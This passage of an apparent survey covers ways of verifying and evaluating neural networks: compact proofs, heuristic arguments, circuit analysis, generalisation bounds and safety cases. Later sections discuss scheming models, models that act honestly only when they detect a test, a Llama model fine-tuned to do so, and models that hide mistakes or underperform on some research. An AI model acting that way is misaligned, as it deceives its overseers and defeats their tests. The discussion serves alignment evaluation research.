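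Each model has a single *attention head*, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text. The head gives each position a weight and outputs a weighted average of what it copies from them. Gross and colleagues found that the heads in all 151 models worked in much the same way. The weight is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one, so a 50 gets about 480 times the weight of a 45. The head therefore mostly copies the largest number.

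They used this understanding to write proofs that a model gets at least a certain share of all inputs right. These were some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also assume the worst about much smaller numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |

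The second proof relies on the head's output being an average. Two different small numbers can't distort an average more than the worse of them would if it appeared twice. For example, a model is right on 3, 17, 50, 8 if it is right on every input that ends in 8 and contains only 50, 8 and 3, and on every input that ends in 8 and contains only 50, 8 and 17. The proof therefore has to cover only combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 262,144.

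The third proof avoids checking even these combinations. Numbers far below the largest get almost no weight, so instead of checking them individually, the proof assumes that whatever the head copies from them is as harmful as possible. This takes little computation, but it lowers the bound.

The strength of the bound depends on how the proof divides up the calculation. Suppose y is between 0 and 10, and a score is the sum of two parts. One part is 10 − y, and the other is y plus something between 0 and 0.1. Each part can be as low as 0, so a proof that bounds them separately can only show that the total is at least 0. If the proof first moves y from the second part to the first, it can show that the total is at least 10. Without such a step, the third proof guarantees an accuracy of only 34.9 percent. To know which quantities to move, Gross and colleagues had to know which parts of the model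 barely vary.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it. A vague or wrong explanation gives a weak bound or a long proof. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this in their own results. Several of their proofs treat the head's weights as depending only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds tended to be tighter for models where this approximation was more accurate.

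### What the explanation leaves over

The description "attend to the largest number and copy it" is approximate. Each model's weights also contain small irregularities that seem to serve no purpose, and a proof has to allow for them.

The head's preference for large numbers comes from multiplying four tables of weights together. The error was small when Gross and colleagues multiplied the tables before simplifying the result. Simplifying each table separately takes less computation, but it required them to assume that the four sets of errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing about accuracy.

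As a simpler example, if a calculation contains 10,000 small errors, each either +1 or −1, their sum could be as large as 10,000. If the errors are independent and each sign is equally likely, the sum will usually be within a few hundred of zero. A proof has to allow for 10,000 unless it includes a reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short reason that a person could understand. Those networks would then be reliable in practice because their errors cancel, but nobody could prove this without doing the whole calculation.

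These models are also far simpler than a real language model, with one layer and none of the ReLU-like units that make up much of a normal transformer. Even so, Gross and colleagues found no way to significantly shorten the part of the proof that covers copying.

### Estimates in place of bounds

They suggest that researchers could settle for describing what typically happens instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has been developing this idea since 2022 under the name *heuristic arguments*. In a heuristic argument, researchers assume that quantities are independent until someone finds a reason why they are not, and then revise the estimate.

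Suppose the input to the small network from earlier sections, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each unit's output then has a variance of about 0.34. If we assume that the two outputs are independent, the variance of y is about 0.68. But whenever one output is positive, the other is zero. Accounting for this reduces the estimate to 0.36, which is correct. A new argument can move a heuristic estimate in either direction, whereas it can only tighten a proven bound. The heuristic estimate isn't guaranteed to lie above or below the true value.

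The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how this kind of estimate differs from testing. Suppose each input to a network consists of 100 yes-or-no values, and a preliminary argument gives an estimate of 0 for the network's average output. Someone then tries 100 random inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A tester would conclude that the average is close to 1, but this kind of estimate would stay very close to 0. The 100 inputs are a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones, and nobody has yet found a reason to expect the same output from the rest. To raise the estimate to 1, someone would have to explain how the network produces that output.

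ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network, that makes estimates of its average output at least as accurate as testing does with the same amount of computing. An explanation could meet this standard by simply stating the average output, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many different questions about the network, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed.

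People would not have to understand the explanation. ARC expects it to be about as large as the network and perhaps just as unreadable, and an algorithm would use it to compute the estimates. This approach does not aim for a short description, but it still relies on the idea that we can learn about cases nobody has tried by knowing *why* a network behaves as it does.

### How far the estimates reach

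The best results so far are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied networks with random weights and up to 256 units per layer. It estimated each network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them.

Their method starts from the distribution of the inputs and estimates each layer's distribution from the one before. It tracks the average and variance of each unit's output and how pairs of outputs vary together. With enough computing power, it also tracks how groups of three or four vary together. A verifier passes shapes through a network in a similar way, but those shapes must contain every possible value, while these distributions only have to be roughly right.

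With two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of the squared error of testing for the same amount of computing. With four layers, the advantage was 10- to 100-fold and was especially large for rare outputs. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than testing. Wu and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of layers, testing does worse once the layers are wide enough, though the proof covers a simpler kind of unit than the ReLU.

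Random weights make this easier because the units have few systematic relationships with each other. Training creates such relationships, and the method may miss them. Wu and colleagues say that handling trained networks will probably require splitting the weights into a structured part and a random part, and that finding the structure may require a record of the training process.

Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks released in January 2026, gives an idea of how hard this is. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

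| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

The smallest network divides its possible inputs into six regions and applies a different linear formula in each. ARC used the weights to show that the network is always right in four regions and goes wrong in the other two only when the two numbers are almost equal. This gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The method won't work for much deeper networks, which can have far too many regions to check one by one.

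ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do in the network with 432 parameters. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others compute the largest number with one position left out, which is lower than the overall largest only if the omitted number was the largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have many connections and no obvious role, and ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well. ARC says an estimate as good as testing would be a major breakthrough.

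Verifiers have proved local robustness for much larger networks, such as VGG-16, but those proofs don't require anyone to understand how the network recognises pictures. Explaining the network's performance on all pictures is much harder.

### When an algorithm matches a network

Many researchers look for a simple algorithm that a network follows, and *causal abstraction* defines precisely what "follows" means. The algorithm must give the same outputs as the network and respond in the same way when someone changes a value partway through the calculation.

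Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. On the input 1, 2, 3, this algorithm's intermediate result is 3 and its output is 6. On 4, 5, 6, the intermediate result is 9. If we run the algorithm on 1, 2, 3 but replace the 3 with the 9, the output is 12. To test the network, we find the internal numbers that we think represent the intermediate result, copy them from its run on 4, 5, 6 into its run on 1, 2, 3, and see whether it also outputs 12. If the network calculates the sum in some other way, it probably won't output 12.

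If the algorithm and the network matched for every possible change, an analyst could study the algorithm instead of the network. In practice, researchers try a sample of changes and report how often the results match, so the limits of testing apply here too.

The test also needs an *alignment map*, a rule for translating between the network's internal numbers and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if this map can be arbitrarily complicated. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal numbers. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from those numbers, calculate what the algorithm would do, and set new internal numbers that make the network give the algorithm's output. Because the map itself carries out the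 algorithm, the match is not evidence about the network.

They also showed that this can happen in practice. One of their tests used sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", where the next word should be "Anna". With a flexible map, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task in up to 100 percent of trials, although they had learned nothing. The smallest trained models also matched the algorithm, although they couldn't do the task.

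The usual reply is to restrict the map, for example to linear functions, which can't carry out the algorithm by themselves. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the problem. But researchers can find an intermediate result with a linear map only if the network stores it in a linear form, and there is evidence that networks store some information in other ways. Researchers may therefore miss an algorithm that the network uses if their map is simple, or find one that isn't there if it is complicated. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between simple and complicated maps.

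In their experiments, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on, which suggests that a map's complexity should count against the explanation. Compact proofs already penalise this complexity to some extent, because the proof has to include the work of applying the map, and a more complicated map makes the proof longer.

### Finding circuits and checking that they hold

A *circuit* is a small set of a network's parts that accounts for some behaviour, such as completing the sentence about Anna and Tom. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form about 10⁴³ sets, so nobody can try them all. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2025 that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable in the worst case, some of them even when an approximate answer is enough. They also found less ambitious versions that a computer can solve efficiently.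 As with verification, the worst-case results don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse.

Practical methods avoid an exhaustive search. For example, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the network. Doubling the number of places roughly quadruples the computation, whereas doubling the number of heads from 144 to 288 would square the number of possible sets that an exhaustive search must check. But a plausible circuit found by a fast method is not guaranteed to be the smallest one or to work on other inputs.

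In a 2023 study, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 for the task with the two names. It included two heads in the first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, which they labelled "duplicate token heads". When a name appears for the second time, such a head gives most of its attention weight to the name's first occurrence.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tests whether these two heads keep this role under small changes to the numbers that represent the text. The researchers wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name. For each head, they tried to prove that the same position keeps the most weight under every change up to a given radius. Unlike the certificates for GPT-2's output, these proofs don't depend on sampled estimates of the error.

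| | Head 0.10 | Head 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the expected pattern with no change | 60 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Certified at radius 0.0005 | 100% | 1.7% |
| Certified at radius 0.001 | 95% | 0% |
| Certified at radius 0.002 | 0% | 0% |

Two heads with the same label can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they behave as labelled. Some of the difference was visible without any proof, since head 0.1 failed to show the pattern in 24 of the 60 original sentences. A missing certificate doesn't show that the head lost its role, because the bounds may have been too loose. At radius 0.002, the method certified neither head on any sentence, perhaps as much because of the method's limits as the heads'.

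These radii are probably too small to include any other sentence, so the researchers' wider five-paraphrase regions are a more realistic test. Small changes had not distinguished two heads in BERT-tiny, but the paraphrases did. The position with the most weight was provably stable in 43 to 57 percent of cases for one head and 0 to 57 percent for the other, depending on the sentence. So a head that looks completely stable under tiny changes may be less stable when someone rewords the text.

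### Rules and exceptions

Even an accurate description of what a network usually does may leave out the cases that matter for safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that this is almost unavoidable. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and much of that complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers. An explanation short enough for a person to follow has to drop most of these exceptions, and systems often become dangerous in unusual situations.

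In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters from the AI company DeepMind, researchers worked for months to find a group of parts that seemed to carry out one task. These parts explained the model's behaviour less well when the format of the task changed slightly. More recently, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected surprising behaviours of language models and tested whether AI agents could predict how the behaviour would change if someone edited the prompt. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal numbers did no better than agents that only read the conversation.

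These results concern current tools. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* accepts that full reverse engineering has been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning, but argues that reverse engineering is still worthwhile because it makes fewer assumptions and could in principle explain more.

Compact proofs offer a more specific reply. They count every input that the explanation doesn't cover as a mistake, so exceptions weaken the accuracy bound but can't make it false. The proof of 95.31 percent accuracy leaves about 790,000 inputs uncovered, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. An analyst could test the uncovered inputs one by one in a model this small, but in a large language model even a tiny uncovered fraction would contain far too many inputs to test, and the dangerous ones could be among them.

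ARC allows explanations as large as the network, so it doesn't need to leave out exceptions to keep them short. It still has to make sure that an explanation covers the right things. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the problem of *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training while secretly pursuing a goal of its own. An explanation of why the model does well in training might leave out the secret goal, because the goal doesn't affect its performance there. If the explanation has limited space, there is no obvious reason to use any of it for scheming rather than for countless other details that don't affect performance.

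*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by the centre's returning executive director, suggests how an explanation might reveal such a problem anyway. Suppose a model tells the truth only when it believes that it is being trained. A full explanation of why its answers in training are true would have to include that belief, and an analyst could then predict that the model will stop telling the truth once the belief changes. This works if the belief helps to produce the good answers. It is less clear that it works if the secret goal has no effect at all until some rare event occurs. (Theoretical results also show that, under standard assumptions, someone can deliberately hide some behaviours in a network so well that no efficient method can detect them.)

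The essay says that ARC is making two bets. The first is that everything a network does has an explanation of the kind ARC wants, which the essay considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network was, which the essay gives less than even odds. It gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

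## Inferring untested behaviour from tested behaviour

Nobody can yet explain a large language model well enough to determine what it will do in untested situations, so developers test the model and infer the rest. When the untested cases come from the same source as the tests, the 3/n bound applies to the model's failure rate on them. It doesn't apply to cases of a different kind, such as when a model that has only answered questions is given control of a company's computers.

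### Arvan's argument

The philosopher Marcus Arvan holds that such inferences can never be reliable. In a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, he argues that no research can establish that a language model is *aligned*, meaning that it behaves in accordance with human values. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025) summarises the argument for general readers. It goes roughly like this:

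1. People can put a language model in endlessly many situations, so there are endlessly many functions it might have learned. (A function here is a complete rule for what to do in every situation.)
2. Whatever researchers observe, in tests or inside the network, covers only a tiny part of those situations.
3. Infinitely many functions fit everything observed so far and still lead to bad behaviour later.
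4. Researchers therefore can't know whether a model is aligned until it has already misbehaved.

Arvan compares two rules. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, then lie. All evidence from before that moment fits both rules equally well. The date has passed without any model taking power, but this eliminates only that one rule, and anyone can write another with a later date.

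Arvan begins by overstating the number of possible prompts, calling it uncountably large. A model that reads a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible prompts, which for GPT-2 is 10⁴⁸¹⁴. The error doesn't matter much, because a finite number can still be far too many to test.

The second step is true of tests but not of all research. A proof about a network can cover inputs that nobody has run it on, as Athavale and colleagues' proof did for every possible combination of 561 sensor readings. The weights are also available before anything goes wrong. If two models would respond differently to the same input next year, their weights must differ today. That difference may be very hard to find, and nobody has a proof of this kind about the honesty of a large language model. But these limits of current methods do not establish Arvan's claim that the task is impossible.

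The third step is correct, but the conclusion follows from it only if "know" means "be certain", or if all the functions that fit the evidence are about equally likely.

### Grue emeralds and free lunches

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about emeralds in the mid-twentieth century. He defined a thing as *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", but if all emeralds are grue, those not examined before the date are blue.

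The *No Free Lunch* theorems put this into numbers. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version that anyone can check by counting. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and we have seen its output on m of them. Then

kⁿ⁻ᵐ

functions fit what we have seen. For any input we haven't seen, equal numbers of these functions give each of the k outputs.

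In their example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and we have seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Most people would guess that 0 gives 0, but 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit these observations, and only one in 19 of them maps 0 to 0. Someone who considers all the functions equally likely learns nothing about the output for 0 from the three observations, and would still learn nothing about it from seeing the outputs for the other fifteen untested inputs.

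If training picked a model at random from all the functions that fit the tests, Arvan would be right. But the same reasoning would rule out all empirical science. Every measurement of gravity so far fits a law under which gravity stops next January. No observation excludes this law, but physicists reject it because it is arbitrary.

It would also rule out Arvan's own recommendation to control AI systems as societies control people, through policing, military force and social incentives. Deterrents have the advantage that they can work on someone whose goals nobody knows. But the evidence that a given deterrent works on a given model is also finite, and it is consistent with the model responding to deterrents only until next January.

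It is hard to say what makes the arbitrary rules arbitrary. Goodman pointed out that we need a date to define "grue" only because we start from "green" and "blue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point about their example. The function that returns its input belongs to a small family, the 361 straight lines. A cubic function that also fits the three observations, but gives 9 for an input of 0, belongs to another family of 361, so we can't use family size to choose between the two functions.

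The past success of simple rules can't settle this either, because that success is itself a pattern that might stop. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that all learning starts from a preference that no data can justify. They propose favouring functions that a short computer program can produce with the help of the information we already have. Not everyone accepts this preference as a foundation, but those who reject it still rely on some other preference when they learn.

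A defender of Arvan can answer that trained models differ from emeralds and gravity in two ways. Training might produce complicated rules that nobody intended, whereas simple laws have served physicists well. A model with bad goals may also have a reason to hide them, as Arvan says, and emeralds have no such reason to look green. These are good reasons to worry about AI in particular, but they are claims about what training tends to produce. Supporting them takes evidence about training, which the number of possible functions doesn't provide.

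### What training favours

People have used a similar count to argue that training is likely to produce scheming models, or *schemers*, an argument the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out in a report. On this argument, a model that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal, but almost any long-term goal can give a schemer a reason to behave well during training. There are therefore "more" schemers than honest models among those that do well in training.

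In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody. They describe a network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, and about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with the examples. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to almost all the other sums. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should have memorised its examples and failed on new sums, but such networks do learn to add.

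Networks can fail in this way. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples, and the resulting networks were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on anything else. Many had weights close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5 percent of new examples right, but ordinary training doesn't end up at such bad networks.

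Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the idea that we should consider all possibilities equally likely if we know of no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how we list the possibilities. *Bertrand's paradox*, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* applied to AI in May 2026, is a famous example. If we draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random straight line across the circle, how likely is the part of the line inside the circle to be longer than a side of the triangle? If we choose the line's two end points at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random distance from the centre, it is 1/2, and if we choose a random midpoint, it is 1/4. "Random" has no definite meaning until we say how the choice is made, which for AI means saying how training works.

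Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge by itself at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their argument doesn't support a figure nearly that low, because showing that a count is no evidence for scheming doesn't provide evidence against it.

Some commenters on the essay also think it should count settings of the weights instead of functions, because training adjusts weights. Suppose a network's weights hold 100 bits of information. If a rule for addition takes up 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ settings add correctly. If a table of memorised answers takes up 90 bits, only 2¹⁰ settings contain it. Settings with the rule outnumber settings with the table by a factor of about 10²¹, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise.

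Its predictions about schemers are less clear, because two effects pull in opposite directions and nobody knows how they balance. Almost any goal can motivate scheming, so the bits that specify a schemer's goal can be nearly arbitrary, while an honest model needs particular ones. But a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, which takes extra computation, and training may select against that.

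Carlsmith accepts that evidence about what training favours would outweigh any count, but asks Belrose and Pope to supply it. They would have to name a property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. "Behaves the same way in training and afterwards" doesn't exclude schemers, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout and so, in one sense, has that property.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues partly supports both sides. They trained a program to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When they put the coin somewhere else in only a couple of percent of the training games, the program learned to go for the coin.

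An astronomical number of strange rules would have fitted those few extra games but failed to lead to the coin anywhere else, and training produced none of them. The original mistake came from a rule just as simple as the intended one. Similarly, for a chatbot, the rule "say what the people grading the answers will believe" is a bigger worry than "tell the truth until midnight on a certain date". The first rule fits most of the same training data as "tell the truth", and there may be only a few rules like it. If so, developers can look for cases in which these rules lead to different behaviour and test those. They could never do this for every function that fits the data.

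### Models that can tell they are being tested

That plan fails if one of the rules is "tell the truth when someone is testing you". Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies this case in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* and reaches a conclusion like Arvan's, but narrower and easier to defend.

Santos-Grueiro describes a model by its policy,

π(a | h, z)

which is the probability that it takes action a, given the conversation so far, h, and a signal z. The signal can be anything the model can detect that is more common in tests than in real use, or less common, such as the tidy wording of an exam question. A model is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on such a signal. Two models are equivalent under a set of tests if every possible set of results is exactly as likely from one as from the other.

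Suppose model A always tells the truth, and model B tells the truth only when a signal z indicates a test. If every test gives off the signal, A and B behave the same way in every test, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart. Passing the tests then shows only that a model belongs to a group that includes both A and B, and running more tests of the same kind can't rule out B.

The result assumes that the number of tests is finite, that testers can see only what the model does, and that the model can detect the signal and is flexible enough to act on it. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can still find failures and measure how well a model complies in the conditions tested. The result doesn't cover evidence from inside the network, but Arvan dismisses that too.

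For A and B to give identical results, B must also recognise every test. Suppose it mistakes one test in 1,000 for real use and then lies in a way that the testers notice. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 tests would have a 95 percent chance of catching it. Developers can therefore catch such systems more often by making tests harder to recognise, for instance by basing them on real conversations. They can also monitor real use, but they would then learn of a failure only after it happened.

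Santos-Grueiro also built a model of type B by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model from Meta. The model complied perfectly when the prompt openly indicated an evaluation, but less reliably when the prompt only implied one. Producing this behaviour took only ordinary training on examples. The result proves that such models can exist, but because this one was deliberately trained to behave this way, it isn't evidence about how often they arise by accident.

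The mathematics is also the same whether a model is deceiving its testers or has merely picked up a habit from exam-like prompts, and the two cases look the same in the tests. They might need quite different remedies, because a wider range of training examples could break a habit but might only teach a deceptive model to recognise more tests.

### Generalisation bounds

EASA, the European aviation regulator, gives this example of a *generalisation bound*, the limit it wants on how much worse a network does outside its training:

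gap < √( (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N )

The gap is the difference between the error rates on new cases and on the training examples. N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong because the examples happened to be unrepresentative. The logarithms are natural.

The remaining term, d, is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of points that the family can sort into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines on a sheet of paper have a VC dimension of 3, because we can place three points so that for every possible grouping there is a line that separates the two groups, but we cannot do this with four.

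With d at 1,000, a million examples and δ at 5 percent, the gap is at most about 9 percentage points. In a large network, d is usually at least as large as the number of weights. If d is a million, still with a million examples, the limit rises to 83 points, so the bound allows a network that made no mistakes on its training examples to be wrong on 83 percent of new cases. Bringing the limit down to one point would take about 124 billion examples. This is why EASA says that the bounds for large models are often too loose to use "without an unreasonable amount of training data".

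The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every network in the family, including ones like those Goldstein and colleagues made, which are nearly perfect on their training data but useless on new data. A tighter bound has to use some fact about the network that training produced.

Compressibility is one such fact. If a program can compress a trained network into B bits, the network is one of at most 2ᴮ possibilities, however many weights it has. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used extreme compression to obtain the first *non-vacuous* bounds for language models, meaning bounds that guarantee better results than random guessing. These bounds treated each document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counted tokens instead, which are far more numerous, and extended the bounds to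 models with 70 billion parameters. At two bits per weight, such a model takes up 140 billion bits, while its training text may contain trillions of tokens.

A guarantee only has to beat random guessing to count as non-vacuous, which is a low standard. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would score 15.6 bits per token, where lower is better. The guarantee also covers only how well the model predicts text on average. A model can predict text very well and still lie to its users, because the text it learned to predict includes text written by liars.

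EASA hopes for sharper bounds in future. Meanwhile, it suggests bounds that use a large separate test set and don't depend on the model's complexity. The 3/n rule is the simplest such bound. All of these bounds assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. EASA (2026) has since published a draft that extends its guidance to systems that operate with no person present, where unfamiliar situations are harder to hand over to a person.

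### Why safety may carry over less well than skill

A model that copes well with new tasks may not cope with them safely. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason, which is that the right way to do a task safely can be much more sensitive to the details of the task than the right way to do it at all.

Suppose a drone has to fly to a target 100 metres away. If the target moves one metre to the right, the direct course changes by about half a degree, so a drone that has learned the courses to a few targets can easily estimate the courses to targets between them. Now put a round no-fly zone, 40 metres across, halfway along the route. The shortest safe route starts about 24 degrees to the left if the target is slightly left of centre, and about 24 degrees to the right if it is slightly right of centre. Moving the target by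 one metre can now change the safe course by 47 degrees, about 80 times as much as before, and a drone that averages the two courses will fly straight through the zone.

The *Lipschitz constant* of a rule measures this sensitivity as the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. Rules with a high constant generally take more examples to learn. Slutzky and colleagues studied simple systems that follow linear equations, where the task is a set of penalties and the solution is a formula for steering the system. In their safe version, the formula must also work well under the worst possible disturbances. They proved that the rule for getting from task to formula can have a higher Lipschitz constant in the safe version, and under some conditions an arbitrarily higher one. This is true even if the system is perfectly safe on every training task.

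They then trained systems to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. One system controlled a simulated drone, and another was a language model that did customer-relations work in a business database. Both kinds of teacher were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

The proof covers only linear systems, and "safety" here means staying out of forbidden states and coping with disturbances. Honesty might be different, since "don't say what you believe to be false" is the same rule for every task, though what counts as honest conduct varies more. An agent that sends emails for a company has to judge what it may leave out, and the answer can depend on one detail of the task. Success on unfamiliar tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will also handle them honestly. Slutzky and colleagues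 think that more safety training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough. They suggest looking for ways to represent tasks that simplify the relation between a task and its safe execution.

### What trained models have done

Experience with real models is mixed. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that language models that learned to follow instructions from English examples can also follow them in other languages. The essay itself cites John Miller and colleagues, who found across many tasks and kinds of network that a network's accuracy on examples like those in its training predicted very well its accuracy on examples that looked fairly different.

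Safe behaviour has carried over to untested situations less reliably than the ability to do tasks. Slutzky and colleagues cite several studies in which agents could carry out new tasks but often failed to do so safely. Santos-Grueiro cites evidence that some models change their behaviour when they detect signs of a test.

Interpreting a good score on an honesty test therefore requires knowing how the model was trained. Suppose two models get the same high score, but developers trained the first on questions much like those in the test and the second on nothing similar. The first model's score is evidence about questions of that kind and little else. The second model's score is much better evidence that the model is honest in general, because its good behaviour has already extended to questions unlike its training.

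The word "honest" also describes a person's character, so calling a model honest suggests that it will behave honestly everywhere. Safe behaviour often fails to carry over to new tasks, so a claim that a model is honest should name the contexts in which someone has checked it. Tests can support the claim that a model rarely makes false statements when it answers medical questions. Those tests don't establish whether the same model would report its own mistakes while running a company's accounts.

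Asking a model about ethics doesn't settle that question either. A model that says it would be wrong to hide a mistake shows that it can recognise the right answer. To learn whether it would hide one, testers have to give it work where it makes mistakes and could hide them.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose one version of a model hides its mistakes in 20 of 100 tests and the next version in only 10, but in 60 of the tests the new version says that it is being tested and hides nothing. It may have become more honest, better at recognising tests, or both. All 10 failures come from the other 40 tests, a rate of 25 percent. In real use, where less would suggest a test, the rate might be closer to 25 percent than to 10. It could also be lower than 10 percent, if the model hid mistakes only because it assumed, without saying so, that nothing was real. An improved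 score is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when the model often recognises tests.

Testers can look for this sort of dependence by giving a model matched tasks that differ only in a feature that shouldn't matter. Santos-Grueiro's experiment with Llama did this by comparing prompts that stated the evaluation openly with prompts that only implied it. Testers could use the same method to check whether a model works equally hard whatever the purpose of the work. Suppose a model completes 30 percent of a large set of coding tasks when they are presented as one kind of research, but 20 percent when the same tasks are presented as another kind. If it reports each time that it did its best, there is reason to doubt that it is honest about its work.

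Neither figure would look suspicious by itself, because a score of 20 percent on hard tasks looks like a lack of skill. Testers can run the same kind of comparison for other features, such as who is asking or whether anyone will check. But they can test only the features they think of, and the results apply only to the version of the model tested, since further training may create a gap that wasn't there before.

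## How safety cases combine the evidence

A proof about a network may not apply to the world the network acts in, and a good test score may not carry over to new situations. Engineers who need to justify a whole system therefore combine several kinds of evidence in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

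*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, *evidence* is something like a test result or a proof, and an *argument* is the reasoning that connects them. Engineers arrange the claims as a tree, in which one overall claim at the top follows from smaller ones. They must also make assumptions about the system's surroundings, and Bloomfield and Rushby say identifying these is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the work.

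### A small example

Suppose a hospital has an assistant, built on a language model, that reads patients' notes and sets the pumps that give them a painkiller. A short program called the limiter checks every setting. It looks up the patient's weight, multiplies it by a fixed dose per kilogram to get the maximum rate, and lowers any setting above that. The hospital wants to show that the assistant causes a dangerous overdose in fewer than one in 5,000 infusions. Its safety case might look like this:

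| Claim | Evidence | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The limiter never passes on a rate above the maximum for the recorded weight | A computer-checked proof about the limiter's code | Proof |
| The recorded weight is more than 10% too high in fewer than 1 in 10,000 infusions | Staff reweighed 30,000 patients and found no such error | Statistics |
| The pump runs more than 5% too fast in fewer than 1 in 10,000 infusions | 30,000 test infusions without such a fault | Statistics |
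| A rate 16% above the correct maximum is still safe for every patient on the ward | A mathematical model of how the body absorbs and clears the drug | Abstraction |
| The assistant cannot cause an overdose in any other way | A review by doctors and engineers | Judgement |

If the recorded weight and the pump are both within their limits, the patient gets at most 1.1 × 1.05 = 1.155 times the correct maximum, which the model of the body counts as safe. One or the other is outside its limits in fewer than 2 in 10,000 infusions, or one in 5,000. (Adding the two rates gives a valid upper limit even if the failures tend to happen together.)

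The arithmetic is right and the limiter's code is proved correct, but the conclusion can still be false. The proof is about the recorded weight, so it doesn't help a patient whose record is wrong. The 30,000 weighings support the claim about records only while staff keep records in the same way. The model of the body may leave out something that matters, such as kidney failure.

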